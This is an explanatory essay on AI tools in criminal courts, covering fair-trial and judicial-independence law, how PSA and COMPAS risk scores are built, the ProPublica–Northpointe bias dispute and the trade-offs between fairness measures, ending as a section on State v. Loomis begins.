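# Aligning AI in courts with due process and judicial independence

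## What do a fair trial and an independent judge require of AI?

Courts and prosecutors use artificial intelligence to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, search case law, assign cases to judges, summarise files and draft decisions. Some of these programs are simple statistical formulas, while others are large language models (LLMs), which learn from vast amounts of text and produce new text. The law already closely regulates the procedures in which they are used. In the United States, the constitutional guarantee of due process requires notice, a real chance to be heard and a lawful, unbiased decision before the state takes liberty or property. Its European counterpart is the right to a fair trial in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR). Neither the US Constitution nor the ECHR mentions software, so lawyers have to work out what each guarantee requires of it.

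### Where AI enters a criminal case

Police arrest Pavel Horn, an invented defendant aged 24, over a warehouse burglary. They seize his phone, and the prosecutor's office runs its 60,000 messages through a search program that picks out 212 as relevant. A language model drafts a charge from those messages and the police report. At the bail hearing, the judge sees that Horn's risk score is "high". A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to be rearrested, miss court or break release conditions. Allocation software then picks the trial judge, who uses a research tool to find similar burglary cases and a language model to summarise the 900-page file. After the hearing, the judge has the model draft the reasons for the conviction. The report that the judge reads before sentencing includes a second score, which estimates how likely Horn is to reoffend over the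 next few years.

Horn's court has unusually many AI tools, but the tools themselves are familiar. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, lists case triage, document search, summarisation, transcription and the evaluation of evidence among existing or proposed uses. The review itself focuses on risk scores, of which COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) are the prominent American examples. The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a body of the Council of Europe, surveyed its network in October 2025 and received 33 responses from the 43 member states it approached. According to CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), 46% of respondents confirmed that their courts use generative AI, mostly for summaries and other editorial help. None reported using it to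 estimate the outcome of a case.

The bail and sentencing tools score people by taking recorded facts about them, such as age, charges and criminal history, and returning a prediction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write this prediction as f(X), where X is the recorded facts. A judge's own prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U is what the judge sees but the database lacks, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and ε is noise, such as fatigue or a defendant's irrelevant mannerisms. The search and allocation programs belong with the scoring tools because they rank or sort what already exists. The programs that draft the charge, the summary and the reasons belong in a separate category because they produce new text.

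Scoring tools and writing tools go wrong in different ways. If a tool gives Horn a 65% chance of reoffending and he never does, that doesn't show that 65% was too high. No fact about Horn alone could show that, so somebody has to check the tool against hundreds of other people. A draft judgment can contain errors that anyone with the file and a legal database can catch, though checking takes some of the time the draft was meant to save. The characteristic error is hallucination, in which an LLM presents invented content, such as a non-existent precedent, as fact. In a summary, hallucination can also mean contradicting the document being summarised, which in Horn's case could be a witness statement. Peluso Lopes (2025), in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, points out that rule-based programs return the same output for the same input, while the output of language models can vary.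 So unless the court keeps a log, Horn's lawyer may never see the text that the judge saw.

### What the defendant can insist on

FindLaw's *Procedural Due Process Under the Fifth Amendment* summarizes the American guarantee as notice and a hearing before an impartial tribunal, with a right to confront and cross-examine witnesses in certain types of case. Justia's *Procedural Due Process Civil* quotes case law requiring that the hearing come "at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner". A defendant who learns of a score only as the bail hearing opens, and cannot find out what went into it, has had only minimal notice.

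Article 6 is more detailed and has a large body of case law. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) summarises the criminal side, but the court's registry wrote it and it does not bind the judges. Article 6 governs the decision on a criminal charge, whereas detention before trial raises the right to liberty in Article 5, and CEPEJ places AI tools that influence custody under Article 5. Horn's two scores may therefore call for different legal arguments, even if they look alike.

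Under Article 6, defendants must receive prompt and detailed notice of the accusation in a language they understand. The same standard applies when an AI model drafts the charge.

Access to the evidence is a harder question. Prosecutors must disclose the material evidence they hold both for and against the accused. In *Natunen v. Finland* (2009), the Strasbourg court found that prosecutors do not meet this duty if they alone decide what is relevant, with no further safeguards for the defence. In *Sigurður Einarsson and Others v. Iceland* (2019), which involved a mass of electronic data, the court treated the defence's ability to help set the sifting criteria as an important safeguard. On that reasoning, Horn's lawyer has a good claim to a say in how the program selected 212 of the 60,000 messages, since the rest may include one that would clear him.

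Each party must also be able to know and comment on everything put before the court to influence its decision. The European Court of Human Rights generally does not ask whether withholding a document did any harm, because the defendant should decide whether the document needs a reply. Arguing that an undisclosed AI score made no difference would therefore do little to help a state's case. The closest precedent for a secret formula is probably *Kartoyev and Others v. Russia* (2021), which concerned expert reports. If the prosecution withholds the technical details behind a report, the defence may be unable to challenge it.

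In *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of a man whom Turkish courts had convicted of belonging to a terrorist organisation, mainly because he had used ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. Peluso Lopes recounts that the intelligence services withheld the raw data, the courts refused an independent examination of it, and the public could download the app until early 2016. The European Court found a violation. Where the defence cannot test decisive electronic evidence directly, the domestic courts must themselves examine its integrity and reliability with the greatest care. The right to disclosure has exceptions, but only where the restriction is strictly necessary and the procedure compensates for the disadvantage to the defence. The guide's examples of interests that can justify a restriction include national security, the protection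 of witnesses in danger and the secrecy of police methods, but not a supplier's trade secrets.

It is less clear whether parties may see material that never leaves the judge's chambers. They don't expect to read a law clerk's memo, and an AI summary seems similar. But in *Reinhardt and Slimane-Kaïd v. France* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights found a breach where the advocate-general, a law officer who makes submissions to the court, had the reporting judge's report before the hearing and the parties did not. CEPEJ takes a wider view in its guidelines, which give parties a right to know which parts of a decision were prepared with help from generative AI.

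Equality of arms is the rule that neither side may be at a substantial disadvantage in presenting its case. It does not require both sides to have identical resources. The court rejected a complaint that the prosecutor sat on a raised platform, because this did not hamper the defence. It has also accepted that an expert's report may be hard to challenge without another expert. So complaining that the prosecutor has better software would not help Horn. He would have a better chance if he asked for someone qualified to examine the software whose results the prosecutor relies on.

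A risk score is hard to reconcile with the demand for an individual decision, because it describes how people who share a defendant's recorded features have behaved. In *Goktepe v. Belgium* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation where a jury could not answer separate questions about each defendant's part in the aggravating circumstances. That case does not settle the matter, because it concerned criminal responsibility and a risk score concerns future conduct. But it suggests that a court cannot substitute group membership for findings about a defendant when deciding what that defendant did.

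Judgments must also give reasons, which a defendant needs in order to appeal. They need not address every argument, but they must answer the ones that decide the case. Article 6 allows juries to convict without giving reasons, which lends some support to defenders of AI who argue that human judgment is inscrutable too. Even then, the accused must be able to understand the verdict, with the help of safeguards such as precise questions to the jury and directions from the presiding judge. A language model poses a different problem from opacity, because it can supply fluent reasons for a result that somebody reached on other grounds. Peluso Lopes describes giving reasons as self-discipline, because having to justify a decision leads people to adjust it. A judge who decides first and then has the model write the justification loses much of that discipline, even if the text is good.

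Finally, the tribunal must be impartial. The Strasbourg court presumes that a judge has no personal bias until someone proves otherwise, and in most cases it asks instead whether any facts would give an outside observer legitimate doubts. Horn would have to point to provable facts about the tool or the people behind it, but he would not have to show that the word "high" prejudiced his judge. Whether he can point to such facts again depends on what he can find out.

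### Independence from whom?

Judicial independence is a judge's freedom to decide on law and evidence without pressure from government, parties, superiors or suppliers. It protects the body that decides the charge, but the European Court of Human Rights makes clear that it does not extend to prosecutors, who are a party to the case. If a ministry built its own priorities into the program that drafts Horn's charge, he would have to seek a remedy through disclosure and equality of arms.

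External independence means freedom from the executive, the legislature and the parties. Peluso Lopes argues that it should also include freedom from suppliers, and gives the example of a company whose research tool omits a line of case law that goes against the company's interests. A judge who relies on the tool has no way to notice the gap. Peluso Lopes says this would arguably breach Article 6. The argument looks strongest where the supplier is itself a litigant, because it is settled law that judges must be independent of the parties.

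Internal independence is freedom from court presidents and fellow judges. *The concept of 'internal judicial independence' in the case law* (2019) traces its history at the European Court of Human Rights, which had found 14 violations since 2000, all in formerly communist countries. In *Daktaras v. Lithuania* (2000), the president of the Supreme Court's criminal division asked that court to restore a judgment that was worse for the defendant, then chose the three judges who would hear the request. Lithuania produced eleven decisions in which the judges had rejected such requests, but it still lost because the defendant's doubts about the court's impartiality were objectively justified. Case allocation is therefore a sensitive power even when no one can prove that it changed a result, whether a president picks the panel by hand or adjusts a program's settings.

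External and internal pressure can also occur together. In *Agrokompleks v. Ukraine* (2011), senior politicians wrote to a court president about a ruling against a largely state-owned company, and the president told two deputies to reconsider the ruling. The European Court of Human Rights found that both external and internal independence had been violated.

The same 2019 article condenses the case law into the rule that there is a breach if a colleague who can exert pressure on a judge tries to influence the decision in a concrete case. This rule is a poor fit for software, because a dashboard that shows how often each judge departs from the suggested sentence bears on every case at once, without anyone sending an instruction about Horn.

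A judgment from Luxembourg, where the EU's highest court sits, gets closer. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Hann-Invest* (2024) the problem was a "registrations judge" at a Croatian appeal court, who could refuse to register a judgment that three colleagues had already signed. In one of the cases he cited no conflicting decision and simply disagreed. The court held the practice incompatible with effective judicial protection. It noted that the legislation did not appear to provide for the power, that clear criteria did not confine it, and that it let someone outside the panel influence the outcome after deliberation. (The terms differ here: the Court of Justice of the European Union uses "internal" for impartiality between the parties and deals with pressure from colleagues under the "external" heading.)

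A program could take the place of the registrations judge and hold back any draft that departs from the usual line of decisions. Authorising the program by statute and publishing its criteria would meet two of the objections, but whoever wrote the criteria would still influence decisions in cases they had not heard.

Not all influence on a judge is unlawful. It depends on how much actual power a person, or a person's software, has over the judge. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation in *Tadić v. Croatia*, summarised in its *Judgment concerning Croatia* (2023), partly because the Supreme Court's president had very little real power to impose his will on the other judges.

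### What alignment means in a court

Alignment is the fit between what an AI system does and what it ought to do. For most products the buyer or developer decides what the system ought to do, but in a court the law does. Suppose a justice ministry, after some bad headlines, asks its supplier to lower the cut-off for "high risk" so that more people like Horn stay in custody before trial. The supplier makes the change, and the program works as the ministry wanted. The tool is still misaligned if the new cut-off steers judges towards detaining people whom the law requires them to release.

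CEPEJ uses "substantive alignment" more narrowly, to mean that a system's stated explanation matches how it actually reached its output. This is valuable, but a system can meet that definition and still produce outputs that conflict with the law.

The legal standard for a fair trial is hard to turn into a specification. The European Court of Human Rights says that no single unvarying rule defines a fair trial, and it usually looks at the proceedings as a whole. An engineer can build in some of the law's requirements, such as giving the defence the inputs to a score, but cannot define fairness as a quantity to maximise.

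A court tool can fail this standard in three ways, and success on one count does not guarantee the others.

Risk tools may predict the wrong thing. They forecast rearrest, a missed court date or a new conviction because those are the events that records contain. Rearrest depends on what the police do as well as on what the defendant does. Judges may also weigh deterrence and retribution, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note, so even a perfect forecast of reoffending would address only part of the question at Horn's sentencing.

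The person who uses the tool may be unable to judge its output because they lack information, for example when nobody outside the company knows the formula. Another cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information should have led to doubt. According to Peluso Lopes, a heavy workload makes this bias more likely even among people who do not much trust the system, so telling busy judges to be sceptical may not be enough.

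Another risk is that the wrong party controls the AI system, including its data, updates and cut-offs. The cut-offs are easy to overlook. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi argue that whether a 35% chance of reoffending counts as "high" is a normative choice that data cannot settle. A programmer who picks the number therefore makes a decision of public law. CEPEJ wants judicial authorities to have exclusive control of judicial data, and courts to be able to change suppliers without losing functions. Yet 74% of the respondents who reported generative AI in their courts mentioned standard products such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT. The guidelines are also inconsistent about who should be in charge. One passage gives exclusive control of the technology to the judiciary, while another gives it to the public authority that runs the judiciary's IT, which is a different body unless judges run their own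 systems.

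## How are recidivism scores made, and was COMPAS biased?

A court that adopts a risk tool also adopts its developers' decisions about which facts count, how much weight each gets and where "high risk" begins. The developers of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) publish those decisions, so a defence lawyer can calculate a score by hand. The company that sells COMPAS, the tool behind the best-known dispute over bias in criminal justice, treats them as a trade secret, and outside researchers have tried to reconstruct them.

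### Scoring a defendant with the PSA

Arnold Ventures built the PSA from about 750,000 cases in 300 US jurisdictions, according to *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025), a study of the tool in New Mexico. The PSA estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court hearing, be arrested again, or be arrested for a new violent offence between release and the end of the case. *How the PSA Works*, the official account from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), lists the nine facts used to calculate the scores. Age is the only personal characteristic among them, and the rest concern the current charge and the defendant's record. Nobody has to interview the defendant. In Dane County, Wisconsin, court employees looked the facts up in online records, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues,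 2020).

Each fact earns points, and the number depends on which event the tool is predicting. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021) give the weights in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*:

| Fact | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2 (3 if aged 20 or younger) |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
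| Prior misdemeanour or felony conviction | 1 | 1 (2 if both kinds) | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions | – | 1 (2 if three or more) | 1 (2 if three or more) |
| Missed hearings in the past two years | 2 (4 if two or more) | 1 (2 if two or more) | – |
| Missed hearing more than two years ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |

The tool converts the points for missed hearings, which run from 0 to 7, to a scale of 1 to 6: 0 points become a 1, 1 a 2, 2 a 3, 3 or 4 a 4, 5 or 6 a 5, and 7 a 6. The points for new arrests run from 0 to 13 and are converted to the same scale: 0 points become a 1, 1 or 2 a 2, 3 or 4 a 3, 5 or 6 a 4, 7 or 8 a 5, and 9 or more a 6. For violence, the tool shows a flag instead of a scaled score once the points reach 4.

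Suppose Pavel Horn, the 24-year-old charged with a warehouse burglary, has an open shoplifting case, one misdemeanour conviction and two missed hearings in the past two years. For the risk of missing another hearing, he gets 1 point for the open case, 1 for the conviction and 4 for the missed hearings. The total of 6 points converts to a score of 5. For the risk of a new arrest, he gets 3 points for the open case, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed hearings. The total is also 6, but it converts to a score of 4. For the risk of violence, he gets 2 points and no flag.

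Small changes to Horn's record would change these results. If one of his missed hearings was a clerk's mistake, his score for missing court would drop from 5 to 4. If he were 22, his score for a new arrest would rise from 4 to 5. If the court counted his burglary as violent, he would have 4 points, just enough for the flag. *Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026), a study of the PSA in Multnomah County, Oregon, shows that the county's list of violent offences includes first-degree burglary. Horn's flag there would depend on which degree of burglary the prosecutor chose to charge.

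Local officials write a decision-making framework that turns the scores into a recommendation, usually a grid with one score along each side. In the version that Ben-Michael and colleagues studied in Dane County, defendants with both scores below 5 and no violence flag got a recommendation for a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court that requires no payment. Everyone else got a recommendation for cash bail. Horn's score of 5 therefore leads to a recommendation for cash bail, and correcting the clerk's mistake would change it to a signature bond.

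In Multnomah County, the same scores would not affect whether Horn is released. Judges there use them only to decide how closely to monitor people they have already agreed to release, and the strictest level is a weekly phone call and perhaps one visit a month. The model grids in APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* also leave out detention, because federal and state law determine who is eligible for it. They exclude money bail too, partly because APPR finds no sound evidence that it makes people more likely to appear in court or improves public safety.

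Ben-Michael and colleagues used the Dane County records to look for a safer rule for the violence flag. When they gave a low enough weight to a new violent crime, they could improve on the existing rule by flagging fewer people, but with a high weight their method defaulted to the existing rule.

Under APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022), staff must report the three scores separately and show the result for each of the nine factors on every report. They may not calculate scores by hand, because people make arithmetic errors. The software can't catch a false entry in the court's records, so the itemised report matters most to someone like Horn, who knows which hearings he missed and could spot the error.

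### COMPAS and its secret formula

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Its maker, Northpointe, is now called Equivant. ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the 2016 investigation that made the tool famous, reported that its core scores come from 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. Northpointe told the reporters that the formula for future crime includes education and whether the defendant has a job, but it declined to share the calculations. Horn's job might therefore affect his COMPAS scores, though not his PSA scores, and he could not find out by how much.

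COMPAS gives a score from 1 to 10. In Broward County, Florida, where ProPublica got its data, 1 to 4 counted as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Each pretrial defendant received at least three scores, for the risk of reoffending, of violence and of failing to appear in court.

Researchers disagree about the general form of the COMPAS formula, a question Northpointe could settle by publishing it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that attempts to reconstruct the formula, including Dressel and Farid's, suggest it is close to a simple weighted sum. But Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, conclude that the score does not change linearly with age, contrary to statements by the model's creator.

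Any formulas kept secret are probably not very advanced. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that most risk tools in use are traditional statistical formulas. The PSA's weights seem to come from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the odds of a yes-or-no event, with the results rounded to whole numbers. The reviewers found only one tool in use with more advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. The evidence that such methods predict crime any better is mixed, perhaps because a short list of facts such as age and past convictions contains few complicated patterns.

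The secrecy therefore harms defendants without clearly improving accuracy. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) lists harms that include the difficulty of ensuring that a score is based on correct inputs and possible violations of due process. The due process question reached Wisconsin's Supreme Court in *Loomis*.

### How accurate are the scores?

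Counting correct predictions is a poor way to test a risk tool. If fewer than 5% of defendants reoffend, a tool that predicts "won't reoffend" for everyone is right more than 95% of the time but is useless. Researchers prefer the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a tool gives a random reoffender a higher risk score than a random non-reoffender. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

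Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, in which AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. An AUC of 0.70 means that, given one person who will reoffend and one who won't, the tool ranks them in the wrong order about three times in ten. Another review, of nine sentencing tools, found AUCs from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.82. In studies of more than 500 people, the range was 0.57 to 0.75.

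Researchers use different standards to judge whether that is good enough. Lovins and Magnuson measured an AUC of 0.633 for missed hearings in Multnomah County and called it "acceptable". On the benchmarks that Severson and colleagues use in New Mexico, the same figure falls on the line between "poor" and "fair". Northpointe's rule of thumb is that an AUC of 0.70 or above is satisfactory. COMPAS did not reach that in Northpointe's own study, which found 0.68, or in ProPublica's, which found 0.66 for the ten-point score.

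A tool can also work in one place and barely work in another. Two studies tested the same nine factors with the same weights. Severson and colleagues, who studied only felony cases, found an AUC of 0.713 for missed hearings in two judicial districts. Lovins and Magnuson found 0.587 for felony cases in Multnomah County. Felony cases take longer there, which gives people more hearings to miss, but the researchers could not establish why the tool did so much worse.

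Local checks are therefore essential, but poor records often make them impossible. Severson and colleagues started with 53,268 cases from six New Mexico districts and could use only 10,872. A large part of the problem was the jails' release logs, which were missing for 50% to 60% of cases in some counties. Many of the rest were handwritten or badly scanned.

Among people with Horn's score of 5 for missed hearings, those two studies found that 50% missed court in New Mexico and 44% did in Multnomah County. Even among people with a 6 for new arrests, the worst possible score, only 40% in New Mexico and 32% in Multnomah County were arrested again before their cases closed.

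The violence flag performs worst. In Multnomah County, 10.1% of flagged people had a new arrest for violence, compared with 5.8% of the others. The AUC was 0.524 there and 0.584 in New Mexico. Violence is hard to predict because it is rare, and a yes-or-no flag discards any detail in the points. Multnomah County keeps the flag out of the reports that judges read, which seems right. Dane County automatically recommends cash bail for flagged defendants, which is hard to defend when the flag predicts violence so poorly.

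The tests behind all these figures rely mostly on defendants whom judges chose to release, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed court or reoffended. If judges detain people for reasons the database doesn't record, such as a threat made in the courtroom, released defendants may differ from detained defendants with the same score.

A tool with a modest AUC might still predict better than unaided people. Dressel and Farid tested this in 2018 by giving lay people recruited online short descriptions of defendants and asking them who would reoffend. The participants did about as well as COMPAS. The result reflected badly on a product with 137 questions, and many critics took it as proof that the software added nothing.

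The test made prediction easier for the volunteers than it is for judges. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain, participants learned immediately after each prediction whether they had been right, so they could adjust. Judges never get such feedback, and people did considerably worse in later experiments without it. The volunteers also saw only a few relevant facts in a tidy format, whereas a judge has to pick them out from police reports, victims' statements and the defendant's manner in court. Dressel and Farid's result still counts against COMPAS, because it suggests that a handful of facts about age and record provide most of the information useful for prediction, but it is weak evidence that judges predict as well as the tools do.

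### Why rearrest is a poor stand-in for offending

Courts have no list of who actually offended, so risk tools learn from official records. APPR defines the PSA's second outcome as an arrest on pretrial release, including by citation or summons. ProPublica counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism. These measures miss people who reoffend without getting caught and include people whom police arrest by mistake.

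These errors would make the predictions less accurate even if they fell evenly on everyone, but they do more harm if police watch some people more closely. Imagine two neighbourhoods, each with 1,000 people on pretrial release, of whom 300 commit a new offence. Police arrest 150 of the offenders in the heavily patrolled neighbourhood and 100 in the other. A tool trained on these records will rate people from the first neighbourhood as 50% riskier, although people in both neighbourhoods offend at the same rate. A validation study would find the tool accurate, because it would test the predictions against the same arrests.

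Police attention can affect a score a second time, through its inputs. A pending charge, which is only an accusation, adds 3 points on the PSA's new-arrest scale, more than any other single fact.

ProPublica quotes Canadian researchers who studied another tool, the Level of Service Inventory, and found that racial differences in scores were more consistent in the United States than in Canada. One explanation they offered was that bias in the justice system may distort the measurement of "true" recidivism. They could not tell from their data whether it did.

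Using convictions as the outcome would filter out some mistaken arrests but add the effects of prosecutors' choices. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi trust studies of missed hearings more, which depend less on police resources. But records of missed hearings also partly reflect official behaviour. Multnomah County counts a missed hearing only if the judge issues a warrant, and Lovins and Magnuson suggest that some of the variation in felony cases comes from how much absence the court tolerates.

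### ProPublica against Northpointe

ProPublica's *Machine Bias* compared individual defendants, including Brisha Borden, a young Black woman with a high score, and Vernon Prater, an older white man with a low one. Borden faced no new charges, while Prater was later serving an eight-year sentence for breaking into a warehouse and stealing thousands of dollars' worth of electronics. COMPAS is wrong so often that two cases cannot show whether it is biased. The serious evidence is in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

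The reporters used Florida's open-records laws to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 assessed before trial and matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth. Some matches were wrong, about 4% in a sample of 400. For the central comparison they used 7,214 people for whom they believed they had two years of follow-up, and they treated medium and high scores alike as "higher risk". These are the results for Black and white defendants:

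| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new offence, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new offence, higher-risk score | 805 | 349 |
| New offence, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New offence, higher-risk score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of higher-risk people who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had marked 45% of Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% of white defendants (349 of 1,488) as higher risk. This share is called the false positive rate. The false negative rate, which is the share of reoffenders whom the tool had marked as low risk, was higher for white defendants. ProPublica also found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same sex and age group with similar records and the same outcome over the next two years.

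Northpointe rejected the analysis. In a 2016 reply, its researchers Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan relied on predictive parity, the condition that people marked high risk reoffend at the same rate in every group. ProPublica's own table supports them fairly well. Among defendants with higher-risk scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended, so a judge could read such a score in roughly the same way whatever the defendant's race. The small difference favoured Black defendants, whose scores slightly understated their rate of new arrests.

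Rudin and colleagues also criticised ProPublica's analysis, arguing that its regression assumed the wrong relation between COMPAS scores and age. After they subtracted their estimate of the age effect, the scores did not necessarily depend on race. They also showed that a model that used only age was as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition. Black defendants in US criminal data tend to be younger than white defendants, so any formula that gives younger people higher risk scores will produce more false positives among Black defendants.

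This weakens the claim that COMPAS contained a hidden penalty for being Black, but doesn't disprove it. Rudin and colleagues could not see the formula either, so the age effect they subtracted was a hypothesis. They mainly concluded that arguing over fairness had distracted people from the formula's secrecy, a problem the courts could readily fix.

There was also a mistake in ProPublica's data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the two-year sample contained too many reoffenders. With a proper cut-off date, the overall rate of reoffending fell from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still held. It did more damage to Northpointe's defence, which relied on the share of people labelled higher-risk who reoffended, because that share depends on the overall rate. If the error rates stay the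 same, the share drops from 61% to about 52% for all defendants together.

ProPublica's error rates follow from its counts by simple division, though later critics sometimes write as if it had miscalculated them. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* states that ProPublica's findings "were not validated", which is too sweeping. The real disagreement is about what unequal error rates prove.

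### Why both sides could be right

This dispute involves four numbers, and three of them determine the fourth. The base rate, p, is the share of a group that reoffends. The precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of people scored as higher-risk who reoffend. The other two are the false negative rate (FNR) and the false positive rate (FPR).

Take a group of N people. Of these, p × N reoffend, and the tool correctly marks (1 − FNR) × p × N of them. For every correct mark there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, simply because of what precision means. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. To get the false positive rate, divide by the number of people who did not reoffend, (1 − p) × N. The group size cancels out, which leaves:

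FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a precision of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people each. In one group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend and the tool marks 300 of them. A precision of 0.6 means it also marks 200 of the 500 people who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%. In the other group the base rate is 0.4. The tool marks 240 of the 400 reoffenders and 160 of the 600 others, a false positive rate of 27%.

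So the tool performs identically for both groups on two measures and very differently on the third, although nobody programmed it to. The designer could lower the third measure to 27% in the first group and keep the precision at 0.6, but the tool would then miss 60% of the reoffenders there instead of 40%. All three measures can be equal across the groups only if the base rates are equal or the tool makes no mistakes.

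Alexandra Chouldechova set out this relation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, reached a similar result for scores that haven't been divided into "high" and "low". If a given score means the same risk in both groups, then the groups cannot have equal average scores both among people who reoffend and among people who don't, with the same two exceptions.

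In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If white defendants had reoffended at the Black rate, with the same precision and false negative rate as before, their false positive rate under the formula would have been 38% instead of 23%. Most of the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica found therefore comes from the difference in recorded reoffending. The rest arises because COMPAS flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders, which also meant flagging more Black defendants who did not reoffend.

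COMPAS was biased if fairness means equal error rates, but close to unbiased if fairness means that a given score corresponds to the same risk of rearrest for everyone. The Broward data cannot show how much of the difference in base rates came from crime and how much came from policing.

### Which measure should a court use?

Predictive parity suits the judge who reads the score, because she needs to know how much risk a label represents. If "high" meant a 60% risk for one group and 45% for another, she could interpret it only by taking the defendant's group into account. Equalising the false positive rates would usually require a different cut-off for each race. Two people with identical records could then get different labels because of their race, which a court would find very hard to justify.

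COMPAS fails this test for sex. In Broward County, 61.2% of the men with high scores reoffended within two years, but only 47.5% of the women did. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but the county did not use it. Ignoring sex made the scores harsher on women than their behaviour warranted, which is evidence against the view that removing sex and race from a formula makes it fair.

Equal error rates matter more from the defendant's side. Someone who would not reoffend, and who may lose a job or a home by sitting in jail, cares much more about the risk of getting the wrong label than about what the label means on average. In Broward County, that risk was almost twice as high for Black defendants. Predictive parity also does not protect against biased records. In the example of the two neighbourhoods, a tool could have perfect predictive parity for arrests and still overstate the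 relative danger from the more heavily policed group.

Error rates depend on who is in a group as well as on how the tool treats each person. A group with many young defendants near the cut-off will have more false positives than a group of older ones, even if the tool applies the same rule to everybody. The age-only model from Rudin and colleagues illustrates this. Unequal false positive rates are a good reason to investigate a tool and to ask whether it should give youth so much weight, but they do not by themselves establish racial discrimination.

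The gap also appears in other tools. ProPublica cites a 2006 study of 532 men on a work-release programme, in which another common tool wrongly classified 42.7% of African Americans as high risk, against 27.7% of white men. A study of 34,000 federal offenders also found higher average scores for Black offenders, but concluded that bias did not explain the difference.

Most official evaluations don't test for either kind of error. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss a review of 11 studies that found pretrial tools about equally valid across racial groups, though three of the studies reported lower validity for defendants of colour. They point out that this finding is based on predictive parity and might have been different if it were based on error rates. Lovins and Magnuson (2026) evaluate the PSA using AUCs and the rate of new arrests at each score. Their AUCs for new arrests were 0.646 for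 white, 0.627 for Black and 0.677 for Hispanic defendants, and they conclude that the PSA is valid for all three groups.

COMPAS would have passed this test despite its gap in false positive rates. In Broward County, ProPublica found almost identical ranking accuracy for white and Black defendants (62.5% and 62.3%), but false positive rates of 23% and 45%. In Multnomah County, 30% of white defendants and 22% of Black defendants fell into the lowest group for new arrests. That difference is compatible with a fair tool, but also with a gap in false positives that nobody has reported.

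Imai and colleagues use a different standard, principal fairness, which takes into account how a decision would affect the defendant. Some defendants would commit a new crime only if the judge released them on lenient terms, others would under any terms, and many never would. A fair decision-maker would treat people within each of these categories alike, whatever their race. This standard comes closer to the purpose of a bail hearing than any comparison of scores with arrests. But nobody can observe which category a defendant belongs to, because the judge makes only one decision in each case, so researchers have to estimate the categories from experiments and assumptions.

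A court can check its own tool without settling the philosophical argument. The four counts for each group in ProPublica's table are enough to calculate precision and both error rates. Any court with complete records could publish the same counts for every cut-off it uses. Severson and colleagues could not have produced such a table by race for New Mexico, because race and ethnicity were missing for 64.6% of the people in their sample.

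## Can a defendant challenge a score?

Eric Loomis could read his COMPAS scores but could not find out how Northpointe's formula produced them. His appeal led to the best-known American ruling on risk scores at sentencing, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State v. Loomis* (2016). All seven justices upheld his sentence, but they restricted how judges may use the scores and required a written warning in every report that contains them.

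### How COMPAS entered Loomis's sentence

Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other three charges but had them "read in", which allowed the judge to take them into account at sentencing.

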